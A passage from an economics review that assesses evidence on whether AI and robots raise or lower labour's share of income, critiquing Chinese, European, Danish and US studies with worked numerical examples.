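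The correction doesn't change the direction of the result, and neither does replacing revenue with value added as the denominator. When Zhu and colleagues divide payroll by value added, which gives the labour share proper, the coefficient is 0.0038, or 0.46 percentage points for one standard deviation. The coefficient is also positive when they count AI patents instead of words (0.0025) and when they drop software and IT service companies (0.0016).

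### More staff, the same machinery

Zhu and colleagues find that one standard deviation more AI goes with about 2.4 per cent lower fixed assets per employee. The number of employees is 2.2 per cent higher, with most of the increase in technical and research jobs, while fixed assets such as buildings and machines do not change. If AI were replacing workers as robots do, one might expect adopters to have more equipment per employee.

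The extra employees are good evidence against large net job losses at these companies. The fixed-asset figure is much weaker evidence about substitution, because a company can replace a clerk with invoice-processing software without adding any machines. Zhu and colleagues point out that companies mostly hold AI as intangible assets, such as platforms and systems, and those assets do rise with AI mentions.

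The size of the hiring effect also raises a question about the "better-paid" part of the argument. Payroll relative to revenue rises by about 2 per cent and headcount by 2.2 per cent, so headcount accounts for the whole increase. On these figures, pay per head grew no faster than revenue. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate regressions, but it suggests that payrolls grew because the companies employed more people, with little sign that average pay rose.

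The controls are a bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues control for a company's total assets and its ratio of assets to revenue, which together come close to holding revenue constant. The regression therefore compares the payrolls of companies with similar sales. If AI also helps a company sell more, the estimate leaves out most of that effect, and extra sales are one of the main ways automation lowers labour's share.

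Their coefficients give an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that one standard deviation more AI raised revenue by 5 per cent with the same assets. At the sample averages, the ratio of assets to revenue would fall by 0.12 and the ratio of fixed assets to revenue by 0.02. Given their coefficients (0.0150 and 0.0175), these changes would lower the payroll ratio by 0.21 percentage points, reducing the overall effect of AI from 0.28 points to about 0.07. The 5 per cent is hypothetical, since Zhu and colleagues do not estimate the effect of AI on sales. But showing that payroll grows faster than income requires evidence about both, and this regression mostly covers payroll.

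### AI patents and the missing firm effects

Xue, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Guangzhou University use patents to reach the same conclusion in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Technology Influence Labor Share*. They identified AI patents by searching the abstracts of patents granted to listed companies for 73 terms, such as "machine learning" and "neural network", and took the logarithm of the number. Their sample has 31,467 firm-years from 2012 to 2022. The outcome is again payroll divided by revenue, which averages 14.4 per cent, although they describe it at one point as the division of value added between labour and capital.

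Companies with more AI patents have a significantly higher payroll ratio, and the association is stronger among companies where the ratio is already high. Xue and colleagues attribute this association to a better-qualified workforce. Companies with more AI patents employ larger proportions of graduates, technicians and researchers, and those proportions are associated with a higher payroll ratio.

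However, the equation that Xue and colleagues estimate includes fixed effects for year, industry and province, but not for the firm. One industry might contain a company that designs chips and another that assembles phones. The designer spends 30 per cent of its revenue on staff and holds dozens of AI patents. The assembler buys in expensive parts, spends 8 per cent on staff and has no AI patents. Even if neither ratio had changed in ten years, industry effects would not remove the 22-point gap between the companies, and it would appear in the regression as evidence that AI raises labour's share.

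The fall from 0.0150 to 0.0023 in the word-count study gives a rough idea of how much such differences can matter. It is only rough because the fall followed the addition of four sets of effects at once, and Xue and colleagues already include three of them. They also match each company that has AI patents with a similar one that has none, but matching on size, growth and profit margin does not make a chip designer comparable with an assembler.

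A third study of listed companies over the same eleven years, also based on AI patents, suggests the opposite. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Skill Premium* (2026) covers 17,825 firm-years, includes firm and year effects, and reports that AI "may also reduce firms' labor income share". Labour's share is a side issue in the paper, and the wording is tentative.

Different controls may partly explain the difference in results. Both studies with positive results hold constant the profit margin and sales relative to assets, while the standard controls in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Skill Premium* include neither. Analysing the same data with and without those two controls would be an easy way to test this. Firm effects alone can't explain the difference, because Zhu and colleagues also include them and get a positive result with patents. Excluding software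 companies can't explain it either, because their word-count result is smaller but still positive without those companies.

### Nearby peers, treaty ports and pilot zones

Firm effects do not rule out reverse causation. Xue and colleagues note that rising labour costs give a company a reason to invest in AI, so a high payroll ratio could lead to AI investment rather than result from it. Both teams use instrumental variables to address this.

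Zhu and colleagues use two instruments. The first is the average AI measure of other companies in the same industry, province and year. The second is based on whether a company's city was a treaty port, one of the places that Qing-dynasty China opened to foreign trade by treaty after 1840. They multiply this by the logarithm of the number of AI companies nationwide in the previous year. The idea is that former treaty ports take up new technology more readily, so the national spread of AI reaches their companies sooner.

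With these instruments the coefficient is 0.0262, eleven times the ordinary estimate. It implies that a one standard deviation increase in AI raises the payroll ratio by 3.2 percentage points, nearly a quarter of its average. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from just below zero to 0.053. The estimate is not significant when the ratio is in logarithms.

Word counts are a noisy measure of AI use. The noise biases the ordinary estimate towards zero, and a valid instrument removes that bias, so the instrumental estimate can be larger for a good reason. But to explain an elevenfold difference, noise would have to make up about nine-tenths of the variation in AI mentions that remains after the controls. The instruments are at least as likely to be picking up something besides AI.

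Peer firms' AI is the more influential instrument and also the more doubtful one. It is valid only if other firms' AI has no direct effect on how a company divides its income, as Zhu and colleagues assume. But if electronics firms across Guangdong start AI projects in the same year, they compete for the same engineers, and a company with no AI has to pay more to keep its staff. Xue and colleagues, in a paper that uses a similar average, argue that AI intensifies competition for skilled people and increases their bargaining power over pay. If they are right, the instrument affects pay directly and is invalid. Zhu and colleagues also do not mention leaving a company's own patents out of the average. If those are included, then in a province with only two or three firms in an industry, the instrument largely measures the company's own AI.

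Treaty ports have the advantage that no company's payroll in 2015 could have influenced a treaty signed in the 1840s. Firm effects also remove any lasting difference between port cities and the rest. But the instrument grows with the number of AI companies in the country, so it measures whether companies in former ports changed differently from others over the period. Anything that raised pay faster in former ports such as Shanghai and Guangzhou than inland, such as housing costs, would look like an effect of AI. The ports also predict AI mentions only weakly, with a t-statistic of 2.0 against 10.8 for the peers, so they contribute little to the result.

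Xue and colleagues' second instrument, the number of internet access points in the area, has much the same problem. Fast-growing cities have more connections, and the internet also changes how companies sell, which affects revenue and therefore the ratio.

Zhu and colleagues compare companies in the ten industries that Made in China 2025 favoured with companies in other industries, before and after the programme's launch in 2015. The payroll ratio rose by 0.69 points more in the favoured industries. At their main estimate of 0.0023, AI could explain all of that difference only if the programme had multiplied AI mentions in those industries by about twenty. Most of the difference probably came from other changes after 2015 in favoured industries such as aerospace, electric cars and medicines.

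From 2019 the government also named a series of AI pilot zones. By the end of 2021 they covered 18 places, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Skill Premium*. Zeng and Zhao (2025), in *The impact of AI development on labor income share of enterprises*, compared listed companies inside and outside the zones from 2016 to 2022 and found that labour's share rose in the zones, mainly for ordinary employees. This is a better comparison than one between whole industries before and after 2015, because the zones started in different years. But it measures the effect of a policy package. They find that the zones raised labour's share partly by making it easier for companies to raise money, and a company with easier credit may hire more people whether or not it uses AI.

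The studies also differ on where the effect is largest. Zhu and colleagues find no effect in labour-intensive industries such as textiles, food and catering, while Xue and colleagues and Zeng and Zhao find a stronger effect in labour-intensive firms. Both results can be true, because Zhu and colleagues classify by industry and the other two studies classify by company, but skilled hiring alone would not lead us to expect both.

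### Robots in Chinese firms

Several Chinese studies find that robots, too, raise labour's share. This is more surprising, because the evidence that a technology lowers labour's share is strongest for robots. *Impact of Industrial Robots on Labor Income Share* (2024) covers listed manufacturers from 2011 to 2019 and measures labour's share as payroll divided by value added. Because it has no data on which companies own robots, it estimates the number in each city from the national number of robots per worker in each industry and where that industry's workers were in 2011.

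After controlling for firm, city and year effects, companies in cities with more robots had a higher labour share. Using robot numbers in American industries as an instrument gives almost the same coefficient, though it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The relationship appears in 2016 to 2019 but not in 2011 to 2015. It also seems tiny. The paper interprets the coefficient as a rise of 0.047 percentage points in the labour share for each 1 per cent of robot penetration. If 1 per cent means one unit on the paper's scale, the increase in average national penetration from 0.14 to 1.55 over the period raised the labour share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

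Using the automation subsidies, Cheng and colleagues found that labour's share fell by about three points at a typical subsidised firm. *Impact of Industrial Robots on Labor Income Share* attributes the negative result in the survey data to an unrepresentative sample, a period of only three years and a yes-or-no question about robots. The first two concerns are reasonable, but the third does not apply to the subsidy study, which measured how much each firm had invested in automation per production worker.

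More fundamentally, the two studies look at different firms. The subsidy study follows firms that bought the machines. The other uses city averages, which cover every listed manufacturer in a city, including those that bought no robots and lost customers to rivals with them. Losing sales tends to raise a company's labour share, as in the earlier example of a bad year. Robots could therefore lower the share at the firms that install them and raise it at their competitors, and the city averages might show a small rise.

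That can't be the whole explanation, because some positive results come from the adopting firms themselves. *Impact of Industrial Robots on Labor Income Share* cites a study by Jin Chenfei, Wu Yang and colleagues of companies in Zhejiang province that took part in a scheme to replace workers with machines. They found a higher labour share at those companies, in the same three years that the subsidy study covers. The paper also cites a survey of firms in Guangdong that found a lower labour share.

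Chen, Yao and Zheng (2024), in *Industrial Robot, Superstar Firms and Labor Income Share Changes*, study Chinese industrial firms from 2000 to 2015 and find that robots raised labour's share overall. Robots also helped the leading firms in each industry gain market power, and the growth of those firms lowered the share.

### Whether the rise lasts

If companies hire for an AI project before it earns anything, their payroll rises before their income does. City data suggest that this happens. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, a different paper from the word-count study with the same main title, covers 287 Chinese cities from 2005 to 2018. It reports that AI raised wages and labour's share in the short run, when it had no measurable effect on productivity. Productivity caught up later, and the long-run effect on labour's share was not significant. *How does AI Affect Labor Income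 Share?*, which uses city and company data from 2010 to 2021, reports a rise in labour's share at both levels.

At the firm with the two engineers, the rise in labour's share can disappear without anyone losing pay. The firm's payroll is 78 and its value added 125 in the first years of the project. If value added later reaches 130 with the same staff on the same pay, labour's share is back at 60 per cent, and any further growth in value added lowers it more. Xue and colleagues still find a positive association when they relate payroll to earlier AI patents, which is some evidence that the rise lasts beyond the first year. But neither they nor Zhu and colleagues estimate how the effect changes as a company gains experience with AI, so their averages may largely reflect companies that were still hiring.

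## The view that AI has changed pay and payrolls little so far: adopting firms in Europe and the United States

In Europe and the United States, firms that adopt AI tend to be somewhat more productive than similar firms. Some pay a little more, and few have cut staff because of AI. Economists who hold this view conclude that AI has so far moved little income between workers and owners. Several of their studies cover the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the latest surveys ran until January 2026.

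Most of these studies measure pay, jobs or sales, but not labour's share, so finding no effect on pay does not show whether the share changed.

### Productivity and pay in European accounts

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) matched company accounts with the European Investment Bank's annual survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States. They count a firm as an adopter if it uses "big data analytics and AI", which covers much more than generative AI. By this measure, 45 per cent of firms with more than 250 employees were adopters, compared with 24 per cent of those with 10 to 49.

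Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI adoption raises labour productivity by 4 per cent on average, with the largest gains at medium and large firms, and does not reduce employment in the short run. Workers at adopting firms also earn more. They attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening, meaning that each employee has more capital to work with.

Productive firms may be quicker to adopt AI, so Aldasoro and colleagues use an instrumental variable. They match each European firm with American firms of the same size and sector that are similar in innovation, investment, management and outside finance, then use the adoption rate among those American firms to predict whether the European firm adopts. The European firm's own performance can't have caused the American firms to adopt AI.

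However, the matching uses the European firm's own characteristics. A well-managed, innovative firm in Lyon is matched with well-managed, innovative American firms, which adopt more AI. Even without AI, the Lyon firm would probably be more productive than its neighbours. The regression controls for country, sector, year and the firm's finances, but if those controls don't fully remove the advantage of good management, some of the 4 per cent is due to management rather than AI.

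The official summary of the study doesn't report the size of the wage gain or labour's share. Labour's share equals pay per worker divided by value added per worker, so the table shows what different wage gains would imply for a hypothetical firm whose labour share starts at 60 per cent and whose value added per worker rises by 4 per cent.

| Rise in average pay | Labour share afterwards | Change |
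|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | −2.3 points |
| 1% | 58.3% | −1.7 points |
| 2% | 58.8% | −1.2 points |
| 4% | 60.0% | none |
| 6% | 61.2% | +1.2 points |

"Higher wages" is compatible with every row except the top one, so labour's share at these firms may have fallen or risen.

Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), two economists at the Bank of Italy, did measure labour's share of income in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*. They linked a survey of Italian firms with at least 50 employees, from the third quarter of 2024, to accounts for 2016 to 2024. About 11 per cent of the firms already used AI. They compared these adopters with the third of firms that called AI unimportant to their business, and left out those that planned to adopt it. They used difference-in-differences to estimate how much more the adopters' results changed between 2016–2022 and 2023–2024 than the other group's.

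Value added per employee rose by 5.2 per cent more at firms that adopted AI. Neither labour cost per employee nor total employment rose significantly more, though the official employment records end in 2023. Labour's share of value added showed no statistically significant change, which is the most direct support for the view that AI has not affected it.

The profit figures in the same study fit that conclusion badly. Operating profit per employee before interest, tax and depreciation, which is roughly value added minus labour costs, rose by 11.9 per cent. Suppose an adopter had value added per employee of 100, of which 65 went to labour and 35 to profit. The estimated gains would raise value added to 105.2 and profit to 39.2, leaving 66.0 for labour. Pay would rise by 1.6 per cent, and labour's share would fall from 65 to 62.8 per cent.

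This calculation is rough because the estimates come from separate regressions and the starting share of 65 per cent is hypothetical. But it suggests that any change in the share was too small for these data to detect, which does not mean there was none. About 1,400 firms answered the AI question, so the number of adopters is probably in the low hundreds. With so few adopters, a fall of two percentage points could easily go undetected, though it would be a large shift over two years.

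There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the gains. Ropele and Tagliabracci control for both the number of employees and sales, so they are in effect comparing firms with the same sales per employee. The extra 5.2 per cent must therefore come from firms keeping more of each euro of sales after paying their suppliers. AI could increase that share by reducing waste, but so could depending less on energy, whose price soared in 2022. The regression may not account for differences in energy use, because it separates firms into only four broad sectors, and a steelworks and a maker of medical instruments both count as manufacturing.

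The survey had no questions about when a firm adopted AI or how much it used, so Ropele and Tagliabracci assume that adoption began to matter in 2023. The survey's examples of AI include cloud computing and robotics, and some adopters may have had robots for years. Mixing these technologies is risky because different firms adopt them. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) found that adoption among Danish firms is highly specific to each technology.

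### Payrolls before and after ChatGPT

Before generative AI, American companies that invested in AI grew quickly, and their workforces grew almost as fast as their sales. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured AI investment at listed US companies from 2010 to 2018 by the share of employees whose résumés showed AI skills. Companies with one standard deviation more AI investment had 19.5 per cent more sales and 18.1 per cent more employees.

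By those figures, sales per worker rose only 1.2 per cent over eight years (1.195 ÷ 1.181), and Babina and colleagues found no significant change. If average pay also stayed the same, a company that had spent 25 per cent of its revenue on staff would now spend 24.7 per cent. But payroll may have grown faster than headcount if the new staff included many AI engineers.

Babina and colleagues attribute the growth to new products. Companies with more AI staff registered more trademarks and product patents, but did not patent more production methods or become more productive. A company that adds products needs designers, salespeople and support staff for each one, so its payroll grows with its sales, which would not happen if it used AI to make the same products with fewer people.

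To check that growth was not simply funding AI investment, Babina and colleagues used companies' hiring networks from before 2010 as an instrument. Companies that already recruited from universities strong in AI research could later hire AI graduates more easily. The instrument predicts growth after 2010 but is unrelated to growth before it. This makes the growth result fairly convincing for the machine learning of the 2010s, when a company needed specialists to use AI, but it may not apply to chatbots, which office workers can use without their company hiring anyone.

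The best payroll evidence on chatbots comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024. (An earlier version circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.) The surveys covered 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces responded in late 2024.

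Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out average effects of chatbots larger than 2 per cent on earnings or hours. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than comparable non-users whose employers did not, but the gap was already that large before ChatGPT existed. Comparing each worker with their own past showed that it did not grow afterwards.

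The 9 per cent figure is also a reason for caution about the European wage result. Aldasoro and colleagues report controlling for country, sector and year, but not for lasting differences between firms. If firms that pay well are the ones that adopt AI, adopters may have paid higher wages before they adopted it. Aldasoro and colleagues' broader definition of AI, or the hiring of more skilled staff, could also explain why they find a wage gain and the Danish study does not.

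Rigid wages probably do not explain why Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI use on earnings in Denmark. Hiring and firing cost little there, and most of the workers surveyed negotiate pay every year. The effect was not significant even among software developers and marketing staff, whose pay is the most flexible. Daily users and people who said they saved more than an hour a day did no better. AI users were more likely to move into better-paid occupations, but too few moved to raise average earnings.

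Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change their total hours or wage bills more than other workplaces did, and they did not cut early-career jobs by more. The estimate for hours again rules out effects above 2 per cent.

A comparison of users and non-users would miss any change that affected both groups equally. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore checked whether the 11 occupations' combined share of all hours and earnings in Denmark had fallen, and found that it had remained stable at 20 per cent. When they asked workers directly, 99.5 per cent of those who did not use chatbots said the technology had not affected their earnings.

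The study does not measure labour's share, because its data on company finances end in 2022. If payroll changed by less than 2 per cent and value added did not change, a labour share of 60 per cent would have moved by less than 1.2 points. But if the time that workers save with chatbots raised value added by 4 per cent, the European estimate for AI in general, then flat payroll would mean a fall to 57.7 per cent.

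Most users (85 per cent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of that work may have brought in money, which would have gone to the firms' owners because pay did not rise. But some of the work clearly brought in none. About 35 per cent of the new tasks that workers attributed to AI consisted of checking its output or complying with rules on its use, and teachers reported having to detect homework written by AI.

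### What executives report

Surveys of executives are more recent than any of these records and include direct questions about the effects of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University ran the surveys without paying respondents, which reduced the risk that people would pose as executives to earn a fee.

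Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, more than 90 per cent of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent said it had not affected sales per employee.

The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that this would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. If AI left average pay unchanged, a labour share of 60 per cent would fall to about 59.1 per cent. AI would have to raise average pay by about 1.5 per cent to keep the share constant.

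Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives over the same winter for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Weighted to represent the US economy, the answers imply that AI will reduce employment by less than 0.4 per cent in 2026. Large companies expected to cut jobs, and small ones expected to add a few.

They expected a larger change in the mix of jobs. Over three years, routine clerical workers would fall by more than 2 percentage points as a share of employment, mostly at large firms, while technical and other jobs would partly make up for the loss. Payroll could rise or fall as a result. Suppose that two clerks on 70 per cent of average pay leave a firm of 100 people. Payroll falls by 1.4 per cent if nobody replaces them, but rises by 1.6 per cent if two engineers on 150 per cent of average pay do.

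Many of the clerks and engineers would work at different companies, according to Baslandze and colleagues. For example, a large insurer might cut clerical staff while a small software supplier hires engineers. A study limited to large companies would then find the fall in the insurer's payroll but miss the rise in the supplier's.

Executives know whether their companies laid people off because of AI, so the 90 per cent figure is strong evidence that few companies had done so by the end of 2025. They are less reliable on what would have happened without AI. If a company hires eight people instead of ten, its executives may not realise that AI was the reason.

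Perceived gains in productivity are also larger than measured ones. On average, the financial executives estimated that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 per cent in 2025. When Baslandze and colleagues calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to AI, they got about 0.8 per cent in high-skill services such as finance and about 0.4 per cent in most other sectors. The researchers suggest that revenue takes time to follow and that better quality does not yet show up in sales. Optimism among the executives would produce the same gap. Under either explanation, a gain that has not reached revenue is not yet income that workers and owners can share.

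The financial executives' past forecasts of sales and wages at their own companies were fairly accurate, which makes these surveys more credible. However, those forecasts were of total growth. Company accounts don't show how much growth is due to AI, so nobody can check the executives' estimates of it in the same way. Employees also had a different outlook from executives. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, American employees expected AI to *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

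### Spending on freelancers

Payment records are more objective than opinions, and one set suggests that AI is replacing paid work. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) tracked the spending of thousands of companies from 2021 to 2025. Stevens is director of applied sciences at Ramp, which supplied the data. Ramp sells software for managing business spending, so a finding that AI saves money is also good publicity for it.

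The study covers only one kind of labour spending, companies' payments to online marketplaces for freelancers such as Upwork and Fiverr, and has no payroll data despite its title. It measures AI spending as payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while AI's share rose from zero to 2.85 per cent.

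Stevens estimated how much companies' spending on AI rose for each dollar they cut from freelance work, by comparing companies that had relied heavily on freelancers in early 2022 with those that had relied on them little. By late 2025, the heaviest users had cut freelancers' share of their spending by about 15 percentage points more than the light users had, and had increased AI's share by 0.8 points more. Stevens reports that the heaviest users spent an extra 3 cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work, while companies with a medium reliance on freelancers spent an extra 30 cents. The 3 cents looks a little low, since 0.8 divided by 15 gives about 5 cents, which would also fit better with the saving of "20 to 25x" that Stevens claims.

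A bigger problem is that companies hire freelancers for projects that end. Stevens ranks companies by their freelance spending in a single quarter, the second of 2022. Some of the top spenders were probably in the middle of an unusually large project, and their spending would have fallen afterwards with or without ChatGPT. Finished projects may also help explain why more than half of the companies that used the marketplaces in 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Interpreting that finding requires knowing how many companies stopped over a similar period before 2022. Stevens does note that the heaviest users were already spending differently before ChatGPT.

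Even if AI caused the whole drop, it would lower a firm's labour share without taking anything from its employees, because a freelancer's fee counts as a purchase from another business and not as payroll. If a firm with value added of 100 and a payroll of 60 replaces 5 of freelance work with AI costing 0.15, its purchases fall by 4.85, its value added rises to 104.85, and its labour share falls from 60 to 57.2 per cent. The freelancers lose 5 of income that was never part of the firm's labour share.

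Cuts in spending on freelance marketplaces also can't explain most of the spending on AI, because AI's share of total spending rose by more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell. Companies may have paid for the rest by hiring fewer employees, cancelling other software or drawing on profits, but Stevens's data don't show which.

### What investors expected

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues found that companies whose employees did work highly exposed to AI gained about 5 per cent in value relative to other companies in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, as Yotzov and colleagues report. This was long before ChatGPT could affect any company's accounts. A company's value reflects the profits that investors expect, so investors evidently expected the owners of the exposed companies to gain.

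Investors may have expected companies to save on pay. Suppose value added is 100, of which owners receive 40 and employees 60. If owners' income rises by 5 per cent to 42 because payroll falls to 58, labour's share falls from 60 to 58 per cent. But investors may instead have expected the same employees to produce more. If value added rises to 105 and payroll to 63, owners still receive 42 and labour's share stays at 60 per cent. A rise in share prices is consistent with either expectation, and two weeks of trading is too short a period to show whether either was right.

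### Recent and shallow adoption

Critics of this view reply that firms have barely begun to use AI, so the small effects to date do not show that later effects will also be small. Surveys support the premise. A European Central Bank study found that about 70 per cent of euro area firms used AI in 2025, but only 7 per cent called their use significant (reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, 2026). In another ECB analysis, two-thirds of firms said their employees used AI tools, but only about a quarter invested in AI (reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds*, 2026).

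Companies also spend little on AI. The median company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues had 118 employees and expected to invest 35,000 dollars in AI in 2026, or around 300 dollars per employee. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI themselves for an average of an hour and a half a week. It would be surprising if so little use had already changed how companies divide their income.

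The short period these studies cover also supports the critics. Babina and colleagues found that companies started to grow faster only two to three years after investing in AI. The Danish records stop two years after ChatGPT's release, and the Italian accounts cover only two years of presumed use. Humlum and Vestergaard themselves compare their results to a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money on training and reorganisation and see the returns later. There are already some signs of returns. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that productivity has recently grown faster in industries that use more AI, though they do not claim that AI caused this.

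Earnings and employment did not change measurably even in Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained their staff. In those workplaces, 93 per cent of workers in the surveyed occupations had used a chatbot at work and 28 per cent used one every day. Shallow use therefore does not fully explain the lack of change in the Danish data, and deeper use of the same kind of tool may not be enough to change payrolls, at least within two years.

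The J-curve is also hard to test while firms are still at the bottom of it, because a technology that will transform payrolls in 2030 can look the same in 2024 as one that never will. It does not predict whether labour's share will rise or fall, since firms might use AI to do without staff or to develop products that need more of them.

In 2024, 11 per cent of the Italian firms had already adopted AI and another 28 per cent planned to do so within two years. If most of those did, a repeat of the study with accounts for 2025 and 2026 would include about three times as many adopters. It would then be more likely to detect a fall of two points in labour's share, if there was one.

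## The view that labour's share is falling mainly for other reasons

American workers' share of income had been falling for two decades when ChatGPT appeared. Economists who hold the fourth view attribute most of that fall to cheaper capital goods, the growth of firms that earn a lot with few workers, higher markups, weaker unions and trade. Their main studies use data from between 1967 and 2016, so they cover robots, computers and the internet but not generative AI.

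### The American record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labour's share each quarter for the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government and households. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the series from a peak of 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960. By early 2000 the share had fallen little more than two points, to 63.9 per cent. It was 54.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026). In September the Bureau put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8 per cent, then a record low.

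Labour's share kept falling in the third quarter, although the Bureau's figure of 53.0 per cent is slightly higher than the one it first published for the second. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026), a series that includes farms, shows labour's share falling at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the second quarter and 2.9 per cent in the third. If the nonfarm share fell at the same pace in the third quarter, the Bureau must have revised its second-quarter figure up by about half a point, to about 53.4 per cent. The fall over the whole year to the third quarter was only a little under one point, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

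Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income (all the income from producing the country's output) in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year 2026 may become the only one since 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

The two figures differ because they cover different people and different parts of the economy. The Bureau's figure includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own work, while the Commerce Department's counts only employees' pay. Gross domestic income also includes the rent that statisticians treat homeowners as paying to themselves, which lowers labour's share because almost none of it is pay. Including government raises the share, because most of government's measured output is its staff's pay.

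Suppose a country's income is 100. Businesses produce 75, of which 37 goes to employees and 3 to the self-employed for their work, so labour's share by the Bureau's method is 40 out of 75, or 53 per cent. Government produces 12 and pays its staff 10. Housing and charities produce the other 13 and pay their staff 3. Employees across the whole economy therefore receive 50 out of 100. Both figures are correct, but because the methods differ, comparing one agency's figure for 2000 with the other's for 2026 would be misleading.

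### What the timing rules out

Labour's share fell by 10.9 points between early 2000 and the third quarter of 2026, and 9.3 points of that fall, or 85 per cent, had happened by the second quarter of 2025. Even at the end of 2025, only 17 per cent of American businesses used AI, according to the Census Bureau survey cited in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). The share has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so about seven points of the fall had happened by then.

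Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, returned to the subject at Yale in November 2026, in a talk the Fed published as *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr dated the start of the fall to 2001 and said that it sped up after the pandemic and became particularly steep in the past year. Barr added that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains. (The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, reports an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that owners who take their pay as profit account for about a third.)

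On one measure, labour's share has not fallen since ChatGPT's release. Joel Prakken's *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) excludes taxes on production and imports from total income, because that money goes to the government rather than to workers or owners. By this measure, labour's share fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022, and had not fallen further by the first quarter of 2026.

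The adjustment matters because customs duties have surged. If workers receive 54 out of 100 and new duties add 1 to the value of output, the official share drops to 53.5 per cent, though no one's pay or profit has changed. But Prakken's data stop before the steep fall in the second quarter of 2026.

All this is strong evidence about AI but weak evidence about automation, because warehouse systems, office software and robots spread during the same years in which labour's share fell. Prakken suggests that software from the dot-com era was a plausible cause of the earlier decline, and expects AI to push the share down too. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate AI. Roytburg traces those gains to a decade of ordinary automation,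 restrained hiring and capital spending. To show that automation was a minor cause, economists need evidence for the other causes.

### Cheaper capital goods

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, made the best-known case that cheaper equipment reduced labour's share. They found that labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012, while the price of investment goods fell by about 25 per cent relative to consumer goods. Labour's share tended to fall more in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. From this pattern they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25, and concluded that cheaper investment goods account for roughly half of the global decline.

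A simplified version of their model gives a similar number. If there are no pure profits, then

capital's share after ÷ capital's share before = (price after ÷ price before)^(1 − σ)

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1.25 and the price ratio is 0.75, capital's share of income is multiplied by 0.75^(−0.25), or 1.075. A rise from 36 to 38.7 per cent for capital means that labour loses 2.7 points, about half of the five-point fall. If σ is 0.7, capital's share is multiplied by 0.75^0.3, or 0.917, and labour gains three points. The explanation therefore depends on the disputed claim that σ is above 1.

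This explanation also overlaps with automation. Investment goods include industrial robots and computers, whose falling prices lead firms to automate, as well as lorries and office blocks, which mostly don't replace workers. In the Chinese subsidy study, only automation equipment significantly lowered labour's share. If that holds elsewhere, a small group of machines that take over tasks caused some of the decline that Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute to cheap capital in general.

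### The growth of firms with low labour shares

A sector's labour share can fall without falling at any firm in it. Suppose two firms each have value added of 100, and the first pays 70 per cent of it to workers and the second 40 per cent. The sector's labour share is 55 per cent. If customers move to the second firm until its value added is 140 and the first firm's is 60, the sector's share falls to 49 per cent.

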